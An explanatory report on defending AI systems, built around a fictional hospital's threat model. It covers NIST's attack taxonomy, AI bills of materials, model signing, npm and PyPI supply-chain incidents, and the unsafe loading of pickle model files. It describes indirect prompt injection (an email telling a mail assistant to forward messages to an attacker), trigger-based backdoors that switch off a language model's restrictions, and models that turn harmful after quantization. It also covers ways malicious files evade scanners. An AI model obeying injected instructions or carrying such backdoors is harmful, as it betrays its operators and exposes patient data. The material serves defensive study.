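# Security technologies for the AI era: countering attacks on AI, AI-based cyber defence and supply-chain security

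## What is defended, against whom, and the terms used

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from data. Programmers write a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights then determine how the system responds to new inputs. This gives the system weaknesses that ordinary programs lack. Someone who can change the examples can change the system's behaviour without touching the code, and someone who can probe the finished system can often find inputs that produce wrong outputs. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

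Security teams also use machine learning to spot intruders, sort warnings and find flaws in software, so AI is both something to defend and a tool for defence. In the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, open for comment until January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists securing the components of AI systems, conducting AI-enabled cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI as separate focus areas.

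The supply chain connects AI's roles as a target and as a defence. A detector that guards a network is a model, and its owner usually gets the code libraries, some of the data and often the weights from elsewhere. An attacker who tampers with one of these parts before the owner receives it can make the detector miss attacks.

A fictional hospital group will serve as the example throughout. It runs several hospitals on one network, and its security team relies on two AI systems. The first is a traffic classifier that the team itself trained on records of the group's network connections. It scores how likely each new connection is to be malicious. The second is an open-weight language model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The team uses it for alert triage, which means reading the alerts that the classifier and other tools raise and deciding which are real and which need action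 first.

### From data to use: where an attacker can get in

Both systems pass through the same stages, though for the language model most of them happen at other companies.

Data collection comes first. The hospital's classifier learns from logged connections, so an attacker who can send traffic to the network creates some of its training data. Labels (malicious or harmless) may also come from outside the hospital. NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes malware classifiers trained on files that anyone can submit. Their labels come from anti-virus signatures, so an attacker chooses the examples but not the labels. Language models need far more text than any one organisation holds. Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains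 and replace the text there.

During training, an attacker might also alter the code, such as a third-party library or even the random number generator. Vassilev and colleagues cite a supply-chain attack that manipulates only the randomness in training to worsen the model's results on classes the attacker chooses. A language model is first pre-trained on a huge body of text, then fine-tuned on example answers and human ratings. Many people may supply those answers and ratings, and any of them could supply bad ones.

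Training produces the weights. Anyone who can edit them can plant behaviour directly, without poisoning any data, and the buyer is unlikely to notice by inspecting them, since nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. The developer saves the weights to a file, which in some formats can also carry code that runs when the file is loaded. Often someone then compresses the file by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Researchers have made language models that look benign at full precision but turn harmful once a user quantizes them with a standard method, so the hospital could test the full-precision version and run the quantized one.

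Developers publish their files in a registry, a site from which others download them. An attacker can upload a doctored model there under a plausible name, or replace a good file if the account that controls it is poorly protected. At deployment, the hospital writes the model's standing instructions (the system prompt) and connects it to logs, mail and other tools. These connections determine how much damage the model can do if it is fooled. In use, both systems take in material that outsiders wrote.

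The team retrains the classifier as the network changes, so data collection continues while the classifier is in use. The real-world poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list all hit systems that also kept learning from newly received material: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.

### How NIST classifies attacks

The taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as the traffic classifier, from generative AI, such as the language model. Within each category, it sorts attacks by stage and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

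An attack takes place during either training or deployment. Attacks on predictive systems have one of three goals. In an availability breakdown, other users lose timely and reliable service. In an integrity violation, the system produces the output the attacker wants. In a privacy compromise, it leaks its training data, its weights or documents it can reach. Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, where a user gets around the owner's restrictions, for instance with a "jailbreak" prompt. Similar methods can serve different goals. In 2008 researchers carried out an availability attack by training a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from ordinary mail, which made the filter reject ordinary mail. The attack on Gmail was an integrity attack, because the attackers wanted their own malicious messages to pass.

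An attacker's capability is what they control, which may include training data, labels, weights, source code or the inputs at the time of use. Some attackers can only send queries and see the answers. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add "resource control", the ability to change a document or web page that the model will read while it works.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the settings) through gray-box (partial knowledge) to black-box (the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries). Researchers use white-box attacks to measure the worst case, and the category includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows the defence. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker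 can also train a substitute model, find attacks that defeat it, and use them against the real target. The weights of the hospital's language model are publicly available, so any criminal can download them and practise attacks on a copy.

### Four attacks, with an example of each

Data poisoning alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in several large campaigns to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier so that other malicious mail would get past it.

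A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues on image classifiers. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The classifier learns to associate the patch with that class and then assigns any image with the patch to it. Accuracy tests on clean images are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because those images don't contain the trigger. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and in one variant the phrase switches off the model's restrictions. In experiments, 250 planted documents have been enough to create a backdoor in a language model. Backdoors in pre-trained models can also survive the buyer's own fine-tuning. The attacker usually has to intervene twice, first to plant the trigger and later to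 present it.

Evasion attacks change a model's input without changing the model. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that someone had altered to fool it. The methods were crude: cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. Evading the hospital's classifier is harder in one respect, because an altered connection must remain valid network traffic and still achieve the attacker's goal, but researchers have built evasion methods that meet such constraints.

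Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In a demonstration that Vassilev and colleagues cite, an email contains text telling the model inside a mail program to forward certain messages to the attacker, and the model follows that instruction. Below, prompt injection means only instructions from someone other than the operator or the user, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. NIST also uses the term for "direct" injection, where the user is the attacker.

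There is little evidence of how common these attacks are outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process, and several of the evasions of commercial malware detectors they list were demonstrations by researchers. The cases with real attackers mostly involve simple tricks. This is only weak reassurance for a hospital, because victims may never notice a successful backdoor.

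### What the defences cannot promise

Vassilev and colleagues write that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack formal security proofs comparable to those behind much of modern cryptography, which hold under stated conditions. Engineers adopt many mitigations because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack can undo them.

Three families of defence against evasion have remained effective: training on attack examples, averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input, and formal verification. Each reduces accuracy, requires more computation, or does both. The taxonomy calls robustness to poisoned models from the supply chain "a critical open problem". Current mitigations do not fully protect against prompt injection, and the advice is to design the application assuming that some injections will succeed.

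According to one theoretical result in the taxonomy, if a language model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, then prompts exist that bring it out, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it still leaves an opening. The result does not show how hard those prompts are to find. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend adversarial testing because it can close many routes and make an attack take more time or money than most attackers will spend.

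NIST published this judgement in March 2025 and planned yearly updates, so particular defences may have improved since. The absence of proofs is a deeper problem than the weakness of any one product. So is the lack of reliable benchmarks, which NIST also criticises, along with papers that routinely report results nobody can compare.

### Reading the measurements

Four measures recur in this field. Suppose the hospital tests its classifier on 100 malicious and 900 harmless connections. The classifier flags 80 of the malicious ones and 45 of the harmless ones.

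The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. People often confuse the two, but if malicious items were much rarer, the false-positive rate could stay at 5% while precision fell sharply.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If an attacker disguises 50 malicious connections and 20 get past the classifier, the rate is 40%. The figure means little unless its source states what counts as an attempt. If three independent tries count as one attempt, and one success is enough, the rate rises to about 78% (1 − 0.6³).

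ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks malicious connections above harmless ones. The detector gives each connection a score, and the team flags those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious connection scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two malicious connections score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the malicious connection scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A high AUC does not guarantee a usable detector, because the area includes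 thresholds that would produce more false alarms than staff could handle.

### The hospital's threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The hospital mainly fears a criminal group that wants to encrypt its systems for ransom or steal patient records. The group can send traffic and email to the hospital, may control one staff computer after a successful phishing message, and can publish files in public registries. The hospital assumes that the group cannot log in to the server where the team trains its classifier.

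| Asset | Attacker | Access | Harm | Task that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic records for training | Criminals with one infected computer | Generate connections that the team later trains on | The classifier learns to pass their traffic | Record where data comes from; limit the effect of poisoned data |
| Language-model file | Impostor in a public registry | Controls the file before download | Hidden code runs on a hospital server | Verify the file's origin; load it safely |
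| Language-model weights | Dishonest or compromised supplier | Controls training or edits the weights | The model dismisses any alert that contains a trigger | Check the finished model for backdoors |
| Classifier in use | Intruder | Shapes traffic and watches what gets through | An attack passes as harmless | Harden the classifier; test it against an informed attacker |
| Alert triage | Anyone whose text reaches a log or mailbox | Writes instructions into a file name or email subject | The model closes a real alert or leaks data | Separate instructions from data; restrict what the model can do |
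| Hospital network and software | Intruder | Exploits an unrepaired flaw | Ransomware or theft of records | Detect intrusions; investigate alerts; fix flaws |

Most of the tasks in the table depend on the assumption about the training server, because an employee with administrator rights, or an intruder who obtains them, could corrupt the data, the code and the weights together. Alert triage could also miss incidents that involve the model itself. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and user accounts may not capture prompt injection or changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The hospital would therefore need to log what its language model reads and does, as well as the traffic around it.

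## Recording where models, data and code come from

The hospital group can protect only the components it knows it has, and outsiders made most of them. For each component, the team wants provenance, a verifiable record of where it came from and what people have done to it since.

The team lists every component, fixes the exact version of each, verifies the publisher's signature if there is one, stores the results, and repeats the checks at every update. Software teams did much of this before language models existed. It is harder with models because much of what matters about them is determined during training, on data that the hospital will usually never see.

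### Listing the parts and fixing their versions

A downloaded language model is a folder containing the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. The team lists these files together with the libraries that load and run the model, the datasets it uses for its own training and testing, and the tools that build and scan its software. People tend to forget the tools, even though these often have access to passwords and can change everything else on the list.

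Names don't reliably identify any of these parts. Hugging Face, the main registry for open-weight models, had 2,669,509 public model repositories at the end of February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 1.1 million in January 2025. A model's name there consists of the publisher's account name and the model's own name, and neither is permanent. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after a publisher deletes an account or transfers a model, someone else can register the abandoned account name and recreate the model's old name. A program that fetches the model by name alone then downloads whatever the new owner has put there.

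The remedy is pinning, which means configuring software to accept only one exact version. The strongest form uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash under a modern algorithm such as SHA-256. Pinning by version number alone fails if the registry starts serving a different file under that number. Checking the hash reveals the change, provided the team got the hash from a source it trusts.

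A pinned library receives no security fixes until someone updates it, so the team needs a schedule for reviewing updates. The team should treat each update as a new component and repeat the checks.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, including the components those are built from. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the official baseline for what an SBOM should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) added a hash and a licence for each component, and the list author's digital signature. The baseline covers AI software but includes nothing specific to models and data.

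The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) filled that gap in May with 50 voluntary elements in seven clusters. One cluster records who wrote the list, when and with what tool. Another describes the whole system, including how data flows between its parts and to external services. The model cluster covers each model's producer, version, hash, architecture, training method, licence and any earlier model it derives from. The dataset cluster covers origin, collection method, labelling, sensitivity and hash. The remaining clusters cover infrastructure, security controls and performance measures.

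Organisations exchange most of this information in two file formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. *Minimum Elements*, a draft mapping that a developer posted on GitHub, represents a model in CycloneDX as a component with the type "machine-learning-model" and a dataset as a component with the type "data". A block named "modelCard" holds the model's parameters and the considerations for its use. SPDX 3 has separate profiles for AI and for datasets, with fields such as "typeOfModel", "informationAboutTraining" and "dataCollectionProcess". It can also link a model to a dataset with the relationship "trainedOn".

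A format's fields are useful only if producers can fill them in. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum, and that some G7 elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for organisations to complete consistently. They propose a shorter baseline that producers could supply today: names, versions, hashes or equivalent identifiers, licences, suppliers and supporting documents, plus the model's original creator and its parent models.

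Friedman and Leiserson do not think the origin and processing history of training data are ready for the same treatment. A dataset may combine material from many countries, its current user may not know how an earlier owner cleaned it, and many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret. So this information, which matters most for poisoning, will often be least complete for the most widely used models. They would keep these fields anyway and have producers write "unknown" in them. That seems right for the hospital, since a blank could also mean that someone forgot to ask.

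The hospital can record more about its traffic classifier because it collected the training data itself. It can note which sensors produced each batch of connections, over which dates, who supplied the labels and what the team filtered out. If it hashes each batch on arrival, it can later show that nobody has edited the stored copy, though the hash cannot reveal whether an intruder generated some of the connections.

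In June 2026 Friedman and Leiserson called practical implementation of AI bills of materials "nascent", though they knew of several companies selling tools for them, at least two open-source projects, and more than one major contractor that claimed to keep such lists internally. Legal requirements are stronger for ordinary software. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The EU's AI Act requires documentation of training data and its provenance for some systems, but not in the form of a bill of materials.

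The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group stresses that organisations also have to connect the list to vulnerability scanners and security advisories, so that when a new flaw is reported in a library, they can go straight to the machines that run that library.

### How model signing works

Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not who made them. An attacker who replaces a model on a web page can replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs the file with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

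The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a scheme for signing models. Its tool hashes every file in the model's folder and, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, writes the hashes and file paths into one list, the manifest. The publisher signs the manifest, so a single signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer. The signature goes in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged. If an attacker swaps only the tokenizer, the signature check will fail.

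By default, the tool uses Sigstore, a public signing service, but publishers can use ordinary key pairs instead. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an identity provider, such as the one behind a company email account, and receives a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to a key, so the publisher has no long-term secret to store or lose. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where publishers can check for signatures that others made in their name.

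Before the model is loaded, the user's copy of the tool recomputes every hash, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature. The user must also state whose signature to expect, because an impostor can put a valid signature on a doctored model under their own name. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool's documentation, specifies that verification must use the same identity and identity provider as signing. The hospital has to learn the right identity from somewhere other than the download page.

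Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying the signature whenever someone uploads the model to a registry, selects it for an application, or uses it as the starting point for further training. Google's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

A valid signature therefore proves that someone with control of the stated identity signed exactly these files, and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that the training data was clean, that the weights contain no backdoor, that the publisher is honest, or that the publisher, rather than someone with stolen credentials, signed the files. A signed file may also contain code that runs when the file is loaded. A model poisoned before signing still passes signature verification, and the signature may give the buyer unwarranted confidence.

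Several large publishers have started signing models. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and IBM has released signatures for models in its open-weight Granite family, partly to collect feedback. Google was building a prototype for its Kaggle registry, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the scheme. These announcements come from publishers and partners in the project, and they don't show that people who download models check the signatures. When the first stable version of the tool came out, Maruseac, who chairs the project, listed dataset signatures among the features still to be built.

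### Attesting how a component was made

A signature covers the finished files, while an attestation is a signed statement about how they were produced. For ordinary software, the best-known framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which also belongs to OpenSSF. A SLSA build attestation identifies the output by its hash and lists the service that built it, the source code and settings that went in, and ideally the other components used. Level 1 requires only that the statement exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 requires that service to isolate builds so that one cannot tamper with another or access the signing key.

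The user checks the statement against an expectation, for instance that a package must come from its official source repository through a particular build service. A package that someone built on a laptop and uploaded with a stolen password would fail this check.

The same kind of statement can describe a model. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by a developer posting as ralphbean, sketches how attestations tied to a model's overall hash could travel with it from training through Hugging Face to a corporate user. But training is much harder to attest convincingly than compilation, which turns source code into a runnable program. Compilation usually takes minutes, and with some care two people can get identical files from the same source, so an outsider can repeat the build and compare hashes. Repeating the training of a large language model could cost millions of dollars. Even then,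 the weights would probably differ slightly, because thousands of processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding errors.

Training data is also harder to review than the source code given to a compiler, because there is too much text for anyone to read and different companies have often processed it in several stages. An attestation could correctly record that a certain dataset produced certain weights, and the buyer still wouldn't know what the dataset contained. This is mostly not a problem for the hospital's own small classifier. The team can save the data, code and random seed, retrain on a second machine, and check whether it gets the same model or one that behaves almost identically.

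### Four kinds of attack and the controls that apply

The simplest attack is to use a look-alike name. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a real one and waits for somebody to mistype. On Hugging Face, the attacker can imitate the publisher's name instead of the model's. For example, Jiang and colleagues flagged as suspicious a Llama model listed under "facebook-llama", when the genuine account is "meta-llama". Researchers compared 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with the 100 most downloaded ones and found 1,574 potentially malicious look-alikes, about 160 of which (10.4%) had suspicious or harmful characteristics. These are a small share of the registry, but an attack can succeed with a single hurried download.

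Checking the signature against an identity obtained elsewhere would stop this attack for any model whose real publisher signs it. For other models, the hospital can keep a list of approved publishers and let its servers download only from an internal copy of approved files. These restrictions also deal with a newer variant, described in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), in which attackers register in advance the package names that language models sometimes invent when writing code.

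Scanning for confusing names is less reliable. Jiang and colleagues examined 601 packages that an earlier detector had flagged by name but in which nobody had found malware. They judged 464 harmless and believed the other 137 were meant for later attacks. Their own detector also uses information such as a package's maintainers and history. In its first three months of use, analysts confirmed that 301 of the packages it flagged were real attacks.

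Shai-Hulud is a self-spreading program that appeared in 2025 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It steals publishing credentials from a developer's machine and uses them to release infected versions of that developer's own packages, which then infect other developers, so it does not depend on anyone mistyping a package name. Imitators have combined this method with look-alike names. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 packages that imitated popular utilities, including AI coding tools.

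In October 2026 a version of the worm infected the npm package of Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents. The package is downloaded about 12,000 times a week, and the malicious code ran as soon as someone installed it. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers detected the infected release about 11 minutes after publication and that a clean version soon replaced it.

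Signatures would probably not have helped here. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, reports that the worm generates valid Sigstore attestations as it spreads. If that is right, the infected package's attestation correctly identified its publisher, but the publisher had been hijacked. Pinned versions would have kept the release out, and so would a rule against installing anything less than a few days old. However, waiting delays urgent fixes and may not stop patient attackers. Jiang and colleagues found that in 32 of 240 confirmed npm attacks that used confusing names, the malware arrived five or more days after the package's first release.

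Cross warns that the worm can delete the victim's home directory when a stolen GitHub credential is revoked, so responders should isolate the infected machine first. To do that, they need to know which machines installed the package.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used Python library that connects programs to many different language models, through Trivy, an open-source security scanner. They compromised Trivy on 19 March 2026. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports that LiteLLM's automated build downloaded the latest version of Trivy each time it ran, and the malicious scanner stole the project's publishing credentials. On 24 March the attackers used these credentials to put two infected versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python registry. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the exposure lasted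 about three hours and that LiteLLM is usually downloaded 3.4 million times a day. At that average rate, there would be about 425,000 downloads in three hours, though not all of them would have been of the infected versions.

If the LiteLLM project had pinned Trivy to a known hash, its build would not have fetched the malicious release. Users who had pinned LiteLLM itself were safe as long as they did not update during those hours. An attestation check might have protected the others. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* reports that the malicious code was absent from the project's public source repository, so users who required packages built from that repository could have rejected the upload. However, few users could have enforced this rule without knowing in advance that the project published attestations for every release.

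Attackers also target the registry itself. Hugging Face disclosed a breach of its systems in July 2026. A suitable control against an intruder inside a registry is a publisher's signature made with a key that the registry never held.

### The hospital's record for one model

Suppose the hospital chooses a model from IBM's Granite family for alert triage. The team downloads it to an isolated machine, verifies it, compresses it to run on the hospital's hardware, and writes the following record.

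| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Published name, exact repository revision, download date | Registry |
| Producer and supplier | IBM; downloaded from Hugging Face | Signature for IBM; download log for Hugging Face |
| Integrity | SHA-256 hash of every file | Recomputed by the team |
| Signature | Valid for the Granite signing identity and its identity provider; tool version 1.1.1 | Identity taken from IBM's instructions |
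| Licence | Copy saved with the model | Publisher's text |
| Parent model and training method | Copy of the publisher's model card | IBM's claim, unchecked |
| Training data | Unknown beyond the publisher's description | Known gap |
| Local changes | Quantized; tool, settings, date and new hashes | Hospital's own signature |
| Software | Every library with version and hash | Generated SBOM |
| Use | Alert triage; reads alerts, logs and email | System owner |
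| Next check | At any update, advisory or change of publisher account | Security team |

The record should include the tool version the team actually ran, because IBM's instructions mention version 1.0.1 in the text but the command beneath installs 1.1.1.

The entry for local changes matters more, because quantization rewrites the weights and IBM's signature no longer matches the files the hospital runs. The team keeps the original, records how it made the compressed version, and signs the result with its own key. The server that runs the model then accepts only files with the hospital's signature. Because some models turn harmful only after quantization, the team must also run its security tests on the compressed version and record the hashes of the files it tested.

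## Loading a model file without running hidden code

The hospital has now verified who published its language model. Before the model can process alerts, a program has to load its files into memory. With some file formats, an attacker's code can run during this step, even if the files have a valid signature.

### How opening a file can run a program

In memory, a model is a set of linked objects, such as layers, settings and arrays of weights. A program saves the model by converting these objects into a sequence of bytes, a process called serialization, and loads it by reversing that process. Python, the main language for machine learning, has a built-in serialization format called pickle, which the widely used PyTorch framework adopted for saving models.

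A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects. A small interpreter inside Python carries them out one at a time. Most do something harmless, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. Some objects need more than plain values, so pickle also has instructions that fetch a function by name from the software on the machine and call it with inputs stored in the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a library in which the object for the weights specifies a function that reads them from a second file. When someone loads the model, the interpreter calls that function.

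The interpreter does not check whether the function has anything to do with models. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, and those commands run with all the permissions of the program loading the model. At the hospital, these permissions could include access to logs and email. The code runs during loading, even if the victim never uses the model. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's official documentation warns about this.

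Pickle is still common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. About 44.9% contained a pickle model, and those repositories had over 2.1 billion downloads a month. That total overstates how often people load pickle files, because 1.7 billion of the downloads went to repositories that also offered the safer safetensors format. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month.

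*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The two samples differ too much to measure a decline, but new publishers seem to be moving away from pickle. The remaining files can turn up in unexpected places. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned language models that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. In the *DITTO* sample, the most popular pickle file without a valid Hugging Face scan result came from the account of IBM's Granite, the model family the hospital chose. Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in it, but the hospital can't infer a file's format from its publisher's reputation.

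### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as an alternative to pickle. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a header in a simple text format, followed by the raw numbers. The loader uses the header to match the numbers to their arrays and copies them into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function. Kellas and colleagues report that the format has undergone independent security audits.

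However, a safetensors file leaves out the model's architecture, the code that defines how the layers fit together. Standard libraries contain this code for well-known language models. For an unusual model, the repository may supply its own Python code, which the hospital would have to review like any other program. Safetensors also doesn't protect against backdoors in the weights, since these consist of numbers rather than code.

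GGUF, a format designed for running language models efficiently, also separates the description from the numbers, and Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in it. TensorFlow's SavedModel and the exchange format ONNX permit some operations that an attacker could abuse in particular settings, though Kellas and colleagues know of no real attacks. Older Keras files could include arbitrary Python code in Lambda layers, according to *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026).

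### Restricting what a pickle file can call

A restricted loader runs the pickle instructions but allows only functions on an approved list, and it stops as soon as a file calls for anything else. PyTorch's weights-only loader works this way and has been the default since version 2.6.

To see how many models this would break, Kellas and colleagues tried to analyse the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and succeeded with 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that was not on the list. Users can add functions, but they must decide for themselves which are safe. Some libraries, including the text-processing library Flair, avoid the problem by switching the restriction off, so someone who loads a Flair model may have no protection even with a recent version of PyTorch.

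PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of permitted objects and functions for each library. It reads the library's source code, starting from the definition of the model, to work out which kinds of object a saved model could contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. At loading time, it replaces anything unlisted with an inert placeholder, so a model can load even if it contains, say, leftover training records that the analysis missed. If the program later tries to use the placeholder, PickleBall stops it.

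The PickleBall paper tested PickleBall and the weights-only loader on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Both blocked all the malicious models. The weights-only loader rejected 95 harmless models (37.6%) and PickleBall rejected 51 (20.2%). All 95 came from four libraries: Flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. The weights-only loader accepted every harmless model from the other 12, so its usefulness depends heavily on which models the user wants to load. PickleBall still rejected 44 of the 63 YOLO models.

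PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and added under 2% to the median loading time. The labour it requires is a bigger drawback. The researchers had to edit some libraries by hand before the analysis would work, and someone has to repeat the analysis when a library changes. PickleBall also relies on the library's source code being trustworthy, so a compromised library could add an attacker's function to the approved list.

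The perfect blocking score also calls for some caution. Existing scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious models, and all of these models used functions that no ordinary model needs. An attacker might instead combine approved functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but don't claim it is impossible.

### Why scanners miss malicious files

A scanner inspects the pickle instructions without running them and reports suspicious functions. Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several of these tools, including PickleScan. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on the site that contained malicious code but carried no "unsafe" label. The company named the technique nullifAI.

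The files differed from ordinary PyTorch models in two ways. They used an unusual compression format, which is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. The pickle data inside was also broken shortly after the malicious instructions, which came at the beginning. ReversingLabs tested the effect of this damage with harmless files. PickleScan checked whether the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error. Python's interpreter ran the instructions in order, so it had already run the planted code when it reached the damage. In the real files, that code opened a connection through which the attacker could send commands to the victim's machine.

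Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to handle broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than a campaign. PyTorch's normal loading function could not open them because of the compression, so most users would have been protected.

JFrog explains in *Unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in picklescan* that PickleScan is reliable only if it interprets a file exactly as PyTorch does. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this condition fails by tracing the loading code of five frameworks. They found 22 routes by which a model file can lead to pickle instructions, many through nested archives or compressed files. For each route, they put an obviously malicious command in a file, so any scanner that found the instructions should have flagged them. Nineteen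 of the routes got past all four scanners they tested (two open-source tools and two online services used by Hugging Face). The best scanner handled the other three only partially.

Some of those gaps have since closed. Protect AI, which runs one of the online services, upgraded its scanner, and the Keras developers closed one route. NVIDIA closed one of two routes in its NeMo framework but postponed fixing the other, saying that a fix would make the software unusable. Qin and colleagues later tried seven of the example files on three open-source scanners, PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling, and none of the scanners could scan any of the files.

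### Why a list of forbidden functions cannot be complete

Even a scanner that finds every instruction has to decide which functions are dangerous. The obvious ones run commands or execute text as code, and they are few and well known. But any other function that passes its input to one of these can do the same damage, even if its name looks harmless. Liu and colleagues searched Python's standard library and three common packages and found 133 functions that an attacker could use. The best scanner missed 89% of them. A typical machine has many more packages installed, and every update can add functions that nobody has examined.

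A longer list wouldn't solve the problem, because some functions have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name is useful to attackers, but many YOLO models also need it. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found no malicious behaviour. Users who see many such warnings may reasonably start to ignore them.

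An approved list avoids the first problem by treating every unknown function as suspect, but it causes more false alarms. On Qin and colleagues' collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, Fickling, which uses a short approved list, flagged 99.5% of the harmless files it could scan. PickleScan, which combines both kinds of list, flagged 28.7%. ModelScan, which relies on forbidden functions, flagged 4.9% but missed 8.4% of the malicious files it scanned, and it failed to scan about a fifth of the collection. These rates exclude files that a scanner could not process, so PickleScan's reported miss rate of 0% does not count the seven files from Liu and colleagues.

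Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, tries to judge how a file uses each function. It follows the file's instructions without executing the risky ones, then gives the relevant steps to a language model, which judges whether the file is malicious. It caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, taking about four seconds per file. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model, and with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model, and the developers have done only preliminary tests of this.

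### Learning to recognise malicious files

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) does not use lists of functions. It trains ordinary classifiers on the proportion of each type of pickle instruction in a file. Its dataset had 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, labelled by translating their instructions into readable Python code.

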